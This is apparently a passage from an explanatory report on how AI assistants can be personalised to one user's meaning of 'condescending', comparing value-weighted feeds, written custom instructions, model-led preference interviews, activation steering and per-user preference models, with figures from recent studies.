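If Joan gives "Knowledge, informativeness" a weight of 0.5 and "Care, compassion, empathy" a weight of 0.8, a practical post about adjusting doses might score 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A post calling everyone a brave warrior might score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and appear above it. She could make the weight for compassion negative, but that would also push down posts she doesn't mind, such as sympathetic ones from other patients.

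Kolluri and colleagues' library is unlikely to include what Joan wants because of how they built it. They started with 145 values from six earlier frameworks and dropped any that a model couldn't judge from a single post. They also left out values whose presence in a post is highly subjective, arguing that ordinary personalization can handle those. Finally, they merged pairs of values whose presence across posts correlated at 0.6 or more. In Joan's grid, "pats me on the head" and "talks down to me" correlate at 0.82, so the same rule would merge them, although reply E shows that she needs both.

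Kolluri and colleagues tested the classifiers against the average rating from five people. The model correctly identified whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, and its ratings were usually closer to the average than a single person's were. This is a sensible test for a shared library, but it doesn't measure whether the model's ratings match a particular user's understanding of a value.

As with other lists, people recognized things they might not have mentioned. The value "obedient", for example, made one user think of "trad wife" videos and want to avoid them. In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to a shorter list from a single framework. In a larger study with 257 people, some of those with a shorter list named values they had looked for and not found. The full library covered 55 of these 84 answers, but it lacked some values related to wealth and identity,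 such as "queerness".

The list also affected what people reported. "Equality" averaged a weight of 0.50 among people who chose from a short list that included it, but only 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets people be more precise, for example by choosing "Tolerance" instead. If so, the weights on the short list partly reflected which values it left out. People with the full library set weights for 49% of the values on average, or about 38 each. They had only about ten minutes to adjust their feeds, so some of those choices were probably quick reactions to a label.

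Kolluri and colleagues propose a "marketplace of values" where users could add and share their own. Joan could publish her filter there for other patients to use. She would need to include her definition of "condescending" and a few borderline cases, since people like her brother mean something else by the word.

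## Steering replies with written instructions

Joan can also give her assistant the definition she wrote for her filter, as an instruction about how to reply. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the software puts the user's stored preferences, as plain text, before the conversation, and the model reads them along with the question. This needs no training and, unlike activation steering, no access to the model's internals, so Joan can change the text whenever she likes. But she depends on the model to interpret her words as she meant them and to keep acting on them.

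### Three versions of one instruction

Joan could write her concept down in at least three ways:

- **A bare word:** "Don't be condescending."
- **A construct with two ends:** "Treat me as capable instead of talking down to me."
- **The construct with borderline cases:** "Treat me as capable instead of talking down to me. I've had type 2 diabetes for twenty years. Talking down includes praising me for asking and telling me basics, such as keeping insulin in the fridge. A blunt 'no, that dose is too high' is fine, but I'd like the safe range and the reason as well. Do tell me about any risk that depends on my kidney results."

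An instruction that uses the word "condescending" without defining it leaves the model to interpret it. If the model uses the word as Joan's brother does, it will cushion its replies more, but Joan rated most of the cushioned replies in her grid as talking down to her. The instruction could therefore make the replies worse for her.

The second version describes what she wants instead, which rules out some misreadings, such as that the model should defer to her about everything. But her brother would readily agree with it too, because it doesn't specify whether praise treats a person as capable, which is what they disagree about.

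The third version does settle it, but no list of cases is complete. Joan's examples don't show what to do with a reply that praises her but also uses her history. The model may also take an example too literally and never mention insulin storage, even when she asks what to pack for a week in Spain in August and will want to hear about keeping her insulin cool.

### What assistants let people set

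All three versions fit easily into the settings of current assistants. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users can write instructions that apply to all their chats, up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the other plans it lists. Joan's longest version has fewer than 400 characters. Her interview transcripts wouldn't fit, so somebody has to condense them first.

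Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes three kinds of written instructions: those for the whole account, those for a single project, and "styles", which control tone and format. If Joan wants Claude to answer medication questions in a different manner from her other questions, a project for them would suit her. In Gemini, users can save facts and requests under "Personal context". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes".

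Providers also offer ready-made options, which are supplied constructs. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the choices "More", "Default" and "Less". More warmth means sounding "more sincere and kind", and the example reply begins "You've got this." Joan would choose "Less", which should remove the cheerleading. But OpenAI defines less warmth as a more neutral tone in a reply of the same length and completeness, so the reminder about the fridge could stay.

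The preset personalities have a similar problem. OpenAI describes "Candid" as "direct and encouraging", but Joan wants directness and can't stand encouragement. "Efficient" is probably her best choice because it gives the answer first and then brief reasoning, though its description doesn't cover what she already knows.

Some tools write the instructions for the user. Google lets people create customized assistants called Gems, and its *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* describes a button that has Gemini expand a few words into fuller instructions. If Joan typed "not condescending" and pressed it, she would get several sentences based on the model's own idea of condescension. Anthropic lets users build a style from a sample of their writing, but Joan's sample would show how she writes, which may not be how she likes to be answered.

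### Letting the model ask the questions

Instead of writing the instruction on her own, Joan could have a model interview her. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructed it to ask an informative question that was easy to answer. The user replied in their own words, and GPT-4 asked another question. After five minutes, the researchers gave GPT-4 the transcript in a separate prompt and had it predict how the user would judge new cases.

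The researchers tried having GPT-4 invent an example for the user to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question. It might ask Joan, "Would this reply annoy you?", "Do you mind being praised?" or "What makes an answer useful to you?"

Researchers tested GATE with 388 participants on three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. The model's score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. A second score also rewarded methods that learned quickly.

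GATE beat the users' own paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the first score and 7 of 10 on the second. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every task, although the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

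On the email task, the model did slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. This could be chance, but some people had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Joan might make the same mistake by writing "never praise me" when she only means praise for asking a question. An invented example could reveal the mistake before the instruction is used.

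Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. On each test question, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to the model or written a paragraph. This suggests the interviews didn't push people in one direction overall, but comparing group averages can't detect individuals who moved in opposite directions.

#### Later questioners

In newer systems, much depends on the form of the questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a simple baseline, a model prompted to interview the user. The model's instructions are to ask one question at a time about how the user wants information presented, with levels to choose from, such as a scale from "brief overview" to "very detailed". It must then write a profile that gives the user's words as evidence for each preference and leaves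 out anything the user didn't feel strongly about.

Joan should ask for the same evidence in her own profile so she can trace a mistaken line back to what she said. The scales are less useful to her because her complaint is about which details the assistant includes. She could choose the middle level of detail and still get the fridge reminder.

An interviewer can also miss things. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a model on interviews about software, using scenarios with a known list of requirements. With the better of two prompts, the model fully drew out up to 61% of the requirements, partly drew out another 13%, and missed about a quarter. Each requirement came up in at least one interview, though, so a second interview might catch some of what the first missed. Nobody has a list of Joan's concerns to check against, and a profile missing a quarter of them could look complete to her.

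People also differ in how they like to be questioned. In the first study for *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to questions seemed to vary more between people than between tasks. To follow this up, the researchers had three participants use the system for three days.

#### Feeling understood and checking less

Answering questions first can make people less careful with an AI assistant's reply. In an experiment from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had three fixed requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's reply respected their answers. The other half got a reply straight away. Two of the three replies each person saw broke one of the requirements, for example by proposing a two-week wait when the lock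 had to be in place within a week.

People who had answered questions felt better understood than the others, but they spent less time reviewing each reply (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% against 61%), so the gap in acceptance between correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups. This suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept any reply, but no worse at telling good replies from bad ones. Some of that willingness was reasonable, because the replies fit their preferences better.

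However, after answering questions, people accepted 60% of replies when the error was in a part the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out an error in a part the questions had covered (23% against 37%). If the assistant asks Joan how she likes to hear about doses and then tells her the wrong dose in the way she prefers, she may be less likely to notice the mistake.

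### Interviews that produce a values card

Values interviews are meant to elicit something more general than preferences about tone. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. They defined a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a friend expresses a value by considering whether it allows an intimate conversation, while checking that it is open is only a practical matter.

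People tend to answer questions about their values with slogans, so the interviewer could follow up by asking what good thing a rule was meant to protect, or about a time the participant had lived by the value. If no story came to mind, it could ask about somebody the participant admired and what that person would notice. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" that the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

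The list makes the card more useful than a single word. The paper shows three cards that could all be called "honesty": one about matching claims to evidence, another about preventing misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in line with one's true self. Joan's card might be called "Treated as capable" and list numbers she can check, signs that the assistant has used her history, and room to make the decision herself. Her brother's card might have the same title but list words that give him confidence.

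Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Neither figure measures whether a card predicts how its owner would judge a reply. To test whether the cards applied beyond the original question, the researchers showed participants some cards from their own scenario and some from the other two. Participants judged both kinds wise to apply about equally often (38.2% and 38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. It could also mean that some cards were broad enough to sound wise in any scenario, like the top of Joan's ladder.

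The cards were also only the first half of a group decision process. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser. The votes produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links, which ranks the values for each kind of situation and is meant to guide one model for everybody. Joan could use the interview and the card without the vote, since other people's idea of wisdom doesn't affect what she finds condescending.

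### Principles from complaints and old chats

Joan has probably already told the assistant much of this in passing. Suppose she once wrote "stop telling me to keep it in the fridge". Turning that complaint into a lasting principle requires choosing how far to generalize it. "Don't mention fridges" is too narrow, since the next reply might explain what insulin is. "Skip things a long-term patient knows" seems about right. "Leave out safety warnings" also fits the complaint, but could hurt her. Because one complaint can't show which principle she meant, the tool should show her a few candidates, each with a reply it would change.

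Several recent systems let people inspect what a model has recorded about them. *Promptile* (2026) searches a user's past prompts for reusable statements of preference, which the user can edit, reorder and insert into a new prompt. Its makers compared it with ChatGPT's built-in memory in a study of 16 people. The research assistant in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) keeps a profile of inferences about the user, who can edit or switch off each one. Such controls would let Joan turn off "prefers no warnings" without losing the rest of what the model has recorded about her.

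Even with these controls, Joan may not know whether the profile is wrong or she has misjudged her own values. For *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted with a bot and later reviewed the values an AI had extracted from their conversations. When the AI's ratings differed from their own, interviewers asked them whether the AI had made a mistake or found a blind spot. Joan might see "values reassurance" in her profile and object, then remember how often she asks the assistant to double-check a dose.

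A profile can also become outdated. In *Leveraging Participatory Personas for Reflexive Co-design of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Guan, Giri and colleagues (2026) worked with 38 young people, parents and youth care professionals on chatbots for well-being. In the preliminary findings, participants wanted these chatbots to ask reflective questions and keep updating the information they hold about a person's circumstances.

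### Long conversations

A good instruction may still lose its effect as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEQUOR* with requirements taken from real chats, such as "Answer in at most 100 words." They simulated 50-turn conversations with eleven models, and another model judged whether each reply met every requirement in force.

| Requirements | Average fall in accuracy, first turn to last | Fall for the best model |
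|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of time because it compares a first turn with one requirement to a last turn with three. If a model met each requirement 80% of the time, independently, it would meet all three only 51% of the time (0.8³), even if its performance on each one never declined. The middle row is a fairer comparison and still shows a large fall. Ten of the eleven models had publicly available weights, and the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was a small model for its generation, so the strongest assistants may do better.

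Joan's third version contains about five requirements, and its borderline cases make it harder for the assistant to follow. She could keep only the two or three requirements that matter most to her. When the researchers replaced an old requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, then often fell faster than before. Restating the instruction may therefore help for a while. Starting a new chat for each medication question would avoid the problem of long conversations, and the assistant would still apply her stored instruction.

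In shorter conversations, the results depend mostly on the model. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one standing requirement and tested them at five points up to turn 12. A reply counted as a success only if it met the requirement and properly answered the current question. Average success fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, but individual models ranged from 62.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 100% (DeepSeek-v4-Flash).

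Zhu and Yuan also asked the model, in a copy of each conversation, to restate the requirement. In 88.6% of the failures, it could correctly state the rule it had just broken. So Joan has to check her assistant by reading its replies, not by asking whether it remembers how she likes to be answered.

Neither study shows how well models follow an instruction like hers. Canaverde and colleagues removed subjective requirements, such as "Write a creative response", because their three judge models had to agree on whether a reply complied. They would probably have removed "Don't be condescending" too. "Don't open with praise" is easier to check, but covers only part of what she means.

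*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models followed preferences less well when users expressed them more implicitly, and also had trouble applying them to new situations. A written instruction therefore works better than a hint such as "yes, I know that."

### Instructions that conflict or don't belong

Models can also follow a stored instruction when they shouldn't. If Joan asks for help with a forum post to somebody diagnosed last week, the model shouldn't apply her instruction to "skip the basics". Yoon and colleagues tested for this mistake with ten invented users, each with five stored preferences about things like tone and emojis. The models wrote messages for these users to 39 formal recipients, and human annotators had decided in advance which preferences suited which message. In one failure, a model wrote a loan application that addressed the bank's loan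 officer as "Financial Wizard".

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With an instruction to be selective | Suitable preferences applied | With an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

Telling the models to apply only the preferences that suited the task helped a great deal and had little downside, but the models still made some mistakes. Newer models may need less prompting, but Joan can guard against these mistakes by adding "This is about replies to me, not messages you write for other people." Yoon and colleagues left out cases where the right choice was debatable, so their figures don't cover cases like a reply that Joan plans to read aloud to her brother.

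Instructions can also contradict one another. According to OpenAI's help page on personalities, a saved memory may override the chosen personality or make it less visible, and a request during the chat can change it. If Joan selects "Friendly" and forgets, she may not know which setting made a later reply open cheerfully.

For conflicts between a user's instructions and the provider's, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command". Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override its hard rules on matters such as serious physical harm. Everything else is a default. The model is supposed to infer the tone a user wants from the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI adds that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

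Joan's wish for less praise and fewer basic explanations should therefore be easy to grant, but the assistant may keep a warning about a dangerous dose whatever she writes. If she finds that warning condescending too, and it remains after she rewords her instruction, she would be wrong to conclude that the model had misunderstood her.

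## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it writes, instead of giving it an instruction to interpret. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Steering relies on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so that moving an activation in a concept's direction makes that concept more prominent in the output.

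Joan can't steer a commercial assistant this way unless its provider offers the option. However, steering doesn't change the model's weights and is easy to turn off.

### From two sets of texts to a direction

The simplest method, difference of means, takes five steps:

1. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't. For Joan, these could be replies that treat her as capable and replies that talk down to her.
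2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Average them over the tokens to get one list of numbers per text.
3. Average these lists within each set. Call the results μ₊ for the replies she likes and μ₋ for the others.
4. Subtract one from the other to get the steering vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. When the model writes a new reply, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength.

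Suppose an activation contained only two numbers instead of thousands. If the replies Joan likes average (2, 3) and the others average (4, 2), then v is (−2, 1). An activation of (5, 2) becomes (4, 2.5) at a strength of 0.5 and (3, 3) at a strength of 1. A negative strength would move the activation towards the replies she dislikes.

### Too little and too much strength

At a low strength, the replies hardly change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and tests the resulting predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength increased, most words related to the concept became more likely up to a point and then less likely again. In the simplified model, unrelated words peaked at lower strengths than related ones. This suggests a middle range in which the concept is clear and the model still has a normal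 variety of words to choose from.

Above that range, a few words dominate the model's output. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for "impolite" included "rude" and "insulting", and those for "sycophancy" (flattery) included "brilliant" and "impeccable".

At extreme strengths, the output stops depending on the question. Models rescale activations before using them, so the direction of an activation matters more than its length. In the two-number example, (5, 2) and (1, 7) are very different activations, but a strength of 100 turns them into (−195, 102) and (−199, 107), which both point in almost the same direction as v. The model can then barely distinguish a question about insulin from one about travel insurance.

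Even weak steering makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the loss grows with the square of the strength:

extra prediction error ≈ c × α²

At small steering strengths, the error is roughly c times the square of the strength, where the constant c depends on the model and the vector. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the error. At large strengths the error levels off, because the output is already unrelated to the question.

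The best strength also varies by prompt, so a setting that suits Joan's questions about diet may be too strong for her questions about doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength at which the output is still normal. The developer can then choose whichever lower strength makes the concept clearest while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

### How steering compares with prompting

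Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting on a large set of concepts. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

As with F1, one low score pulls the harmonic mean down. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and difference of means scored 0.239.

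Simple steering does much better when the target is broad. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets at three levels of detail in their benchmark, SteerEval. For example, a broad target was to express autonomy, a more specific one was to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific was to use the word "self-authored". The benchmark combines the same three scores, but each runs from 0 to 4. Averaged over personality, sentiment and language features, the overall scores for one model, Gemma-2-9B, were:

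| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering was as good as prompting for broad targets, but difference of means was no better than doing nothing when the target was exact wording. If this carries over to Joan's concept, a vector might be good at making the model treat her as capable in general but bad at making it state a safe dose range.

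For broad personality targets, steering with difference of means scored slightly higher overall than prompting (3.10 versus 2.99) and much higher for expressing the concept (3.16 versus 2.57). Prompting did better on at least one of the other two scores. Increasing the steering strength generally raised the concept score, but past a certain point the replies followed instructions less well and became less fluent.

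Xu and colleagues tested only single replies, so SteerEval doesn't show whether steering lasts through a long conversation. Written instructions tend to lose their effect as a conversation goes on. Steering might help with this problem because a developer can apply the vector to every new reply.

#### Trained vectors and their side effects

Instead of subtracting averages, a developer can train the vector by adjusting it until the model is more likely to produce the example replies. RePS works this way. A newer method, PrOSV, learns the strength at the same time and changes only a few tokens at the start and end of the user's prompt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, tested it on AxBench:

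| Model | Prompting | Difference of means | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | – | 1.102 |

PrOSV beat prompting on two of the three models, though the test on Qwen covered only 100 concepts, compared with 500 for the others.

The same vectors lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems much more than prompting did. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B answered 97.0% correctly. Prompting it to express a concept reduced this to 93.4%, PrOSV reduced it to 79.2%, and a trained vector applied to the whole text reduced it to 6.9%. Some loss is natural when a model has to work an extra concept into a maths answer, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the prompted model had to do it too. Joan often asks about doses, so steering could give her a respectful reply that gets the calculation wrong.

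#### When a vector fails

A steering vector can fail even when the model has a usable direction for the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. They recorded activations at one of several formatting markers at the end of each prompt. Vectors from one marker worked for 74.5% of the fears and vectors from another for only 10.3%, but the second marker did better for moods (99.0% against 72.5%). Choosing the marker automatically, along with two other improvements, let them steer the model towards about 95% of all the concepts, compared with less than half for earlier methods.

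Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The developer turns up the feature that seems to match the concept. AxBench found that this worked poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and got scores close to those of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. But Bao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may not have a feature for the concept.

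Most of these tests used small models, many of them from 2024, so the exact scores may not apply to the strongest assistants.

### Models designed to be steered

Developers can also make a model easier to steer by changing how they train it. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Mancelle-3B with a separate control channel. During training, the channel received a list of features, drawn from a set of 844, that were present in or absent from the next stretch of text. The model could read this channel, but the text it was processing couldn't change the channel's contents.

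Steering Mancelle-3B had about as strong an effect as prompting two better-trained models of similar size, though Mancelle-3B's replies were worse overall. The steering was also much harder to undo. When an attacker added text designed to remove the concept, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the prompted models, kept 26%. This resistance could keep the cheerful tone of a pasted forum post from affecting the reply, but it might also make the model less responsive when Joan has had a bad day and asks it to be gentle.

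The trade-off was weaker general ability. Mancelle-3B answered 35% of the questions on a broad knowledge test correctly, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had far more training data, answered 57% correctly.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a larger model, Steerling-8B, around more than 33,000 named concepts. Its predictions pass through these concepts, as in a concept bottleneck classifier, but a separate channel carries information the concepts don't cover. Someone can change a reply by turning a concept up or down. On standard tests, the model's average score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

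Even a list of 33,000 concepts is still supplied to the user. An automatic system extracted the concepts from millions of documents and merged similar tags. If one of them is called "condescending", Joan would still have to find out how it changes a reply about insulin.

### Whose meaning the vector carries

The examples used to compute a steering vector determine what concept it represents, and in most of this research a language model wrote them. AxBench used 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that showed the concept, and the other half were the steered model's ordinary replies. For "condescending", GPT-4o-mini might write sneering replies. A user might instead find "What a great question!" condescending, and steering away from the sneering replies could fail to reduce that phrase or even make it more common.

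Other studies rely just as much on the model's interpretation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts for each concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues added a sentence such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" to half of their prompts and looked for how this changed the activations. For SteerEval, a language model wrote both the concepts and the example answers, though professional annotators then checked them. The annotators could tell whether an answer fitted the definition, but not whether the definition would suit a particular user.

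The scoring has the same limitation. In Bao and colleagues' tests on AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the examples and judged the replies. A vector that matched GPT-4o-mini's concept of condescension perfectly could score well and still produce replies that annoy Joan.

Adjusting the strength can't fix a vector that points the wrong way. Suppose that v is the direction Joan needs, with a length of 1, and that w is the direction somebody else has supplied, also with a length of 1. Let c be their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Moving a distance α along w leaves a squared distance to v of

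1 − 2αc + α²

The remaining distance is smallest when α equals c, where it is √(1 − c²). At that setting, 44% of the original distance remains if c is 0.9, and 91% remains if c is 0.41.

For Mancelle-3B, Castillo and colleagues built some steering vectors from contrasting examples and others from a one-sentence description of the same concept, using a learned translation from sentences to features. The average similarity between the two was 0.41 for concepts they hadn't used to train the translation. Matching the sentence to the names of the features instead gave 0.03.

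Distance between vectors is only a rough guide to how different the replies will be. In one set of attacks on Mancelle-3B, steering from a sentence was almost as effective as steering from examples (concept scores of 0.97 and 1.06), despite the low similarity between their vectors. But the judge checked for a concept in its general sense. Joan and her brother would both use "condescending" in their descriptions, and only their examples would show that they disagree about praise.

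### Building a vector from Joan's own examples

Joan's rated replies could replace the model's examples, but they need some preparation because v contains every average difference between the two sets. On her grid's scale from "blunt" (1) to "cushioned" (5), the replies that treat her as capable average 2.3, and those that talk down to her average 3.7. A vector built from these two sets would probably also make the model's replies blunter, which she doesn't want.

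She can avoid much of this by editing each reply that talks down to her, changing only what bothers her. In reply E, for example, she would cut the reminder to keep insulin in the fridge but leave the other warnings. Because both versions answer the same question in nearly the same words, the topic and most of the style cancel out when the developer subtracts one version's activations from the other's. Xu and colleagues asked for minimal edits between their paired answers for the same reason.

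#### How many examples she would need

The number of examples for building a steering vector varies widely across studies. SteerEval provides 70 pairs per concept, AxBench uses 72 examples on each side of the contrast, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 on each side. An early method by Turner and colleagues used a single pair. None of these studies measured how many examples it takes to capture what one person means by a concept.

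A rough calculation shows what the number depends on. Subtract one reply that talks down to Joan from one that doesn't, and the result is v plus noise from everything else that differs between them. Let R be the average squared length of this noise divided by the squared length of v. Averaging over n differences divides the squared noise by n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise will be almost at right angles to v, so the similarity between the estimated vector and the true one is about

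1 / √(1 + R/n)

Suppose R is 20 for separate replies and 4 for edited pairs. These values are invented, and real ones would vary with the model and the concept.

| Examples on each side | Separate replies | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With these values, ten edited pairs are nearly as good as seventy separate replies on each side. The six replies in Joan's grid would give a very poor vector.

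A developer can check the real figure without knowing R. Split Joan's pairs into two random halves, build a vector from each, and measure the similarity s between them. Under the same assumptions, the vector built from all the pairs has a similarity to the true one of

√(2s / (1 + s))

If the halves have a similarity of 0.6, the full vector is at about 0.87. Comparing the halves tests reliability but not validity. If every reply Joan edited also became shorter, both halves would point towards shorter replies and agree closely.

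Occasional inconsistency in Joan's judgements does little harm. If she gets a random share e of her pairs the wrong way round, the average difference becomes (1 − 2e)v. At e = 8%, the vector keeps its direction but is 16% shorter. A slightly higher strength can make up for that, although noise matters a little more when the vector is shorter. Concept revision is more serious. If she changes her mind about praise from other patients halfway through, the vector will average her old and new concepts, and no strength setting can separate them.

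Joan could also put a few of her pairs straight into the prompt instead of building a vector. In SteerEval, adding three pairs to the prompt raised the average score from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but made almost no difference on Gemma-2-9B. These scores were higher than those of any steering method on the same models. Adding more than three pairs usually helped little, and it sometimes hurt scores for exact wording. Prompting with pairs is therefore a sensible first attempt, especially as it works with ordinary assistants.

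#### Combining many people's choices

If Joan doesn't want to prepare dozens of pairs, a developer could start from other people's data. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, used PRISM, a collection of users' preferences between AI replies, to steer how toxic a model's replies were. It extracted one direction from all the users' choices, then personalised the steering by combining a few safety-related directions, weighted differently for each user. On the hardest types of prompt, steering with the shared direction moved Llama 3.1 8B's replies 24% to 31% closer to the preferred level of toxicity.

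Fitting weights takes much less data than fitting a new vector, but weights can only combine existing directions. Directions for insults and threats wouldn't help Joan, because the replies she dislikes are always polite.

### Sliders and choices for ordinary users

Few people have tried steering a chatbot themselves. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 users three ways to control the strength of a steering vector, and compared these with prompting alone. Users could set a slider, choose between pairs of replies to calibrate the strength, or let the system learn their preferences. Steering helped the conversations match preferences that users hadn't stated, but the researchers acknowledge that their baseline was weak. Users preferred different interfaces depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and seeing what the system was doing.

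GPT-4o also wrote the examples behind the vectors in this study. Participants could choose how strongly to apply a preference, but they couldn't define it. That may be enough for a simple preference, such as how much to spend on dinner, because most people agree on what "cheap" means, but it isn't enough for "condescending". Bo and colleagues discuss using a person's own data instead, which would suit her better.

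A slider could still help Joan detect a bad vector. If she compares replies at several strengths without knowing which is which, and never prefers a steered reply to the unsteered one, the vector probably doesn't match her concept. The vector could instead be too weak or damage the replies in other ways, so she should check how the replies changed before discarding it.

*Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (2026) extends the slider idea by letting users combine several personality traits, each with its own strength. The system chooses suitable layers automatically and limits how far steering can disrupt the text. The tests used a language model as judge and a standard personality questionnaire, which the steered model filled in. The sliders changed the model's apparent personality in these tests, but a user might disagree with the judge about what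 counts as warm.

*Choice Vectors* (Watson, 2025) proposes a system much closer to what Joan needs. Users would repeatedly choose between two options, and the system would turn their choices into vectors for steering the model. The paper reports user studies of the choice interface and describes an experimental procedure for creating the vectors, so the complete system is best read as a proposal. If Joan used it, the options would need careful matching. If she picked a reply without praise over a longer one with praise, we couldn't tell from that choice alone whether she objected to the praise or the length.

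## Learning a person's values from choices

Joan could skip the definitions and edited examples and pick the reply she prefers whenever the assistant offers two. A reward model would then have to infer what her choices have in common. Developers usually pool such choices from many people. Learning from one person is harder because she makes few choices and each can have several explanations.

### From choices to weights

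The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a score s, and the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

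A single score for each reply can't suit both Joan and her brother. In the personal version, a reply's score is a weighted sum of its scores on several concepts:

s(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + …

The concept scores x describe the reply and are the same for everyone, while each user has their own weights w. *FaST* (2025) uses this form, and for each user it learns only the weights.

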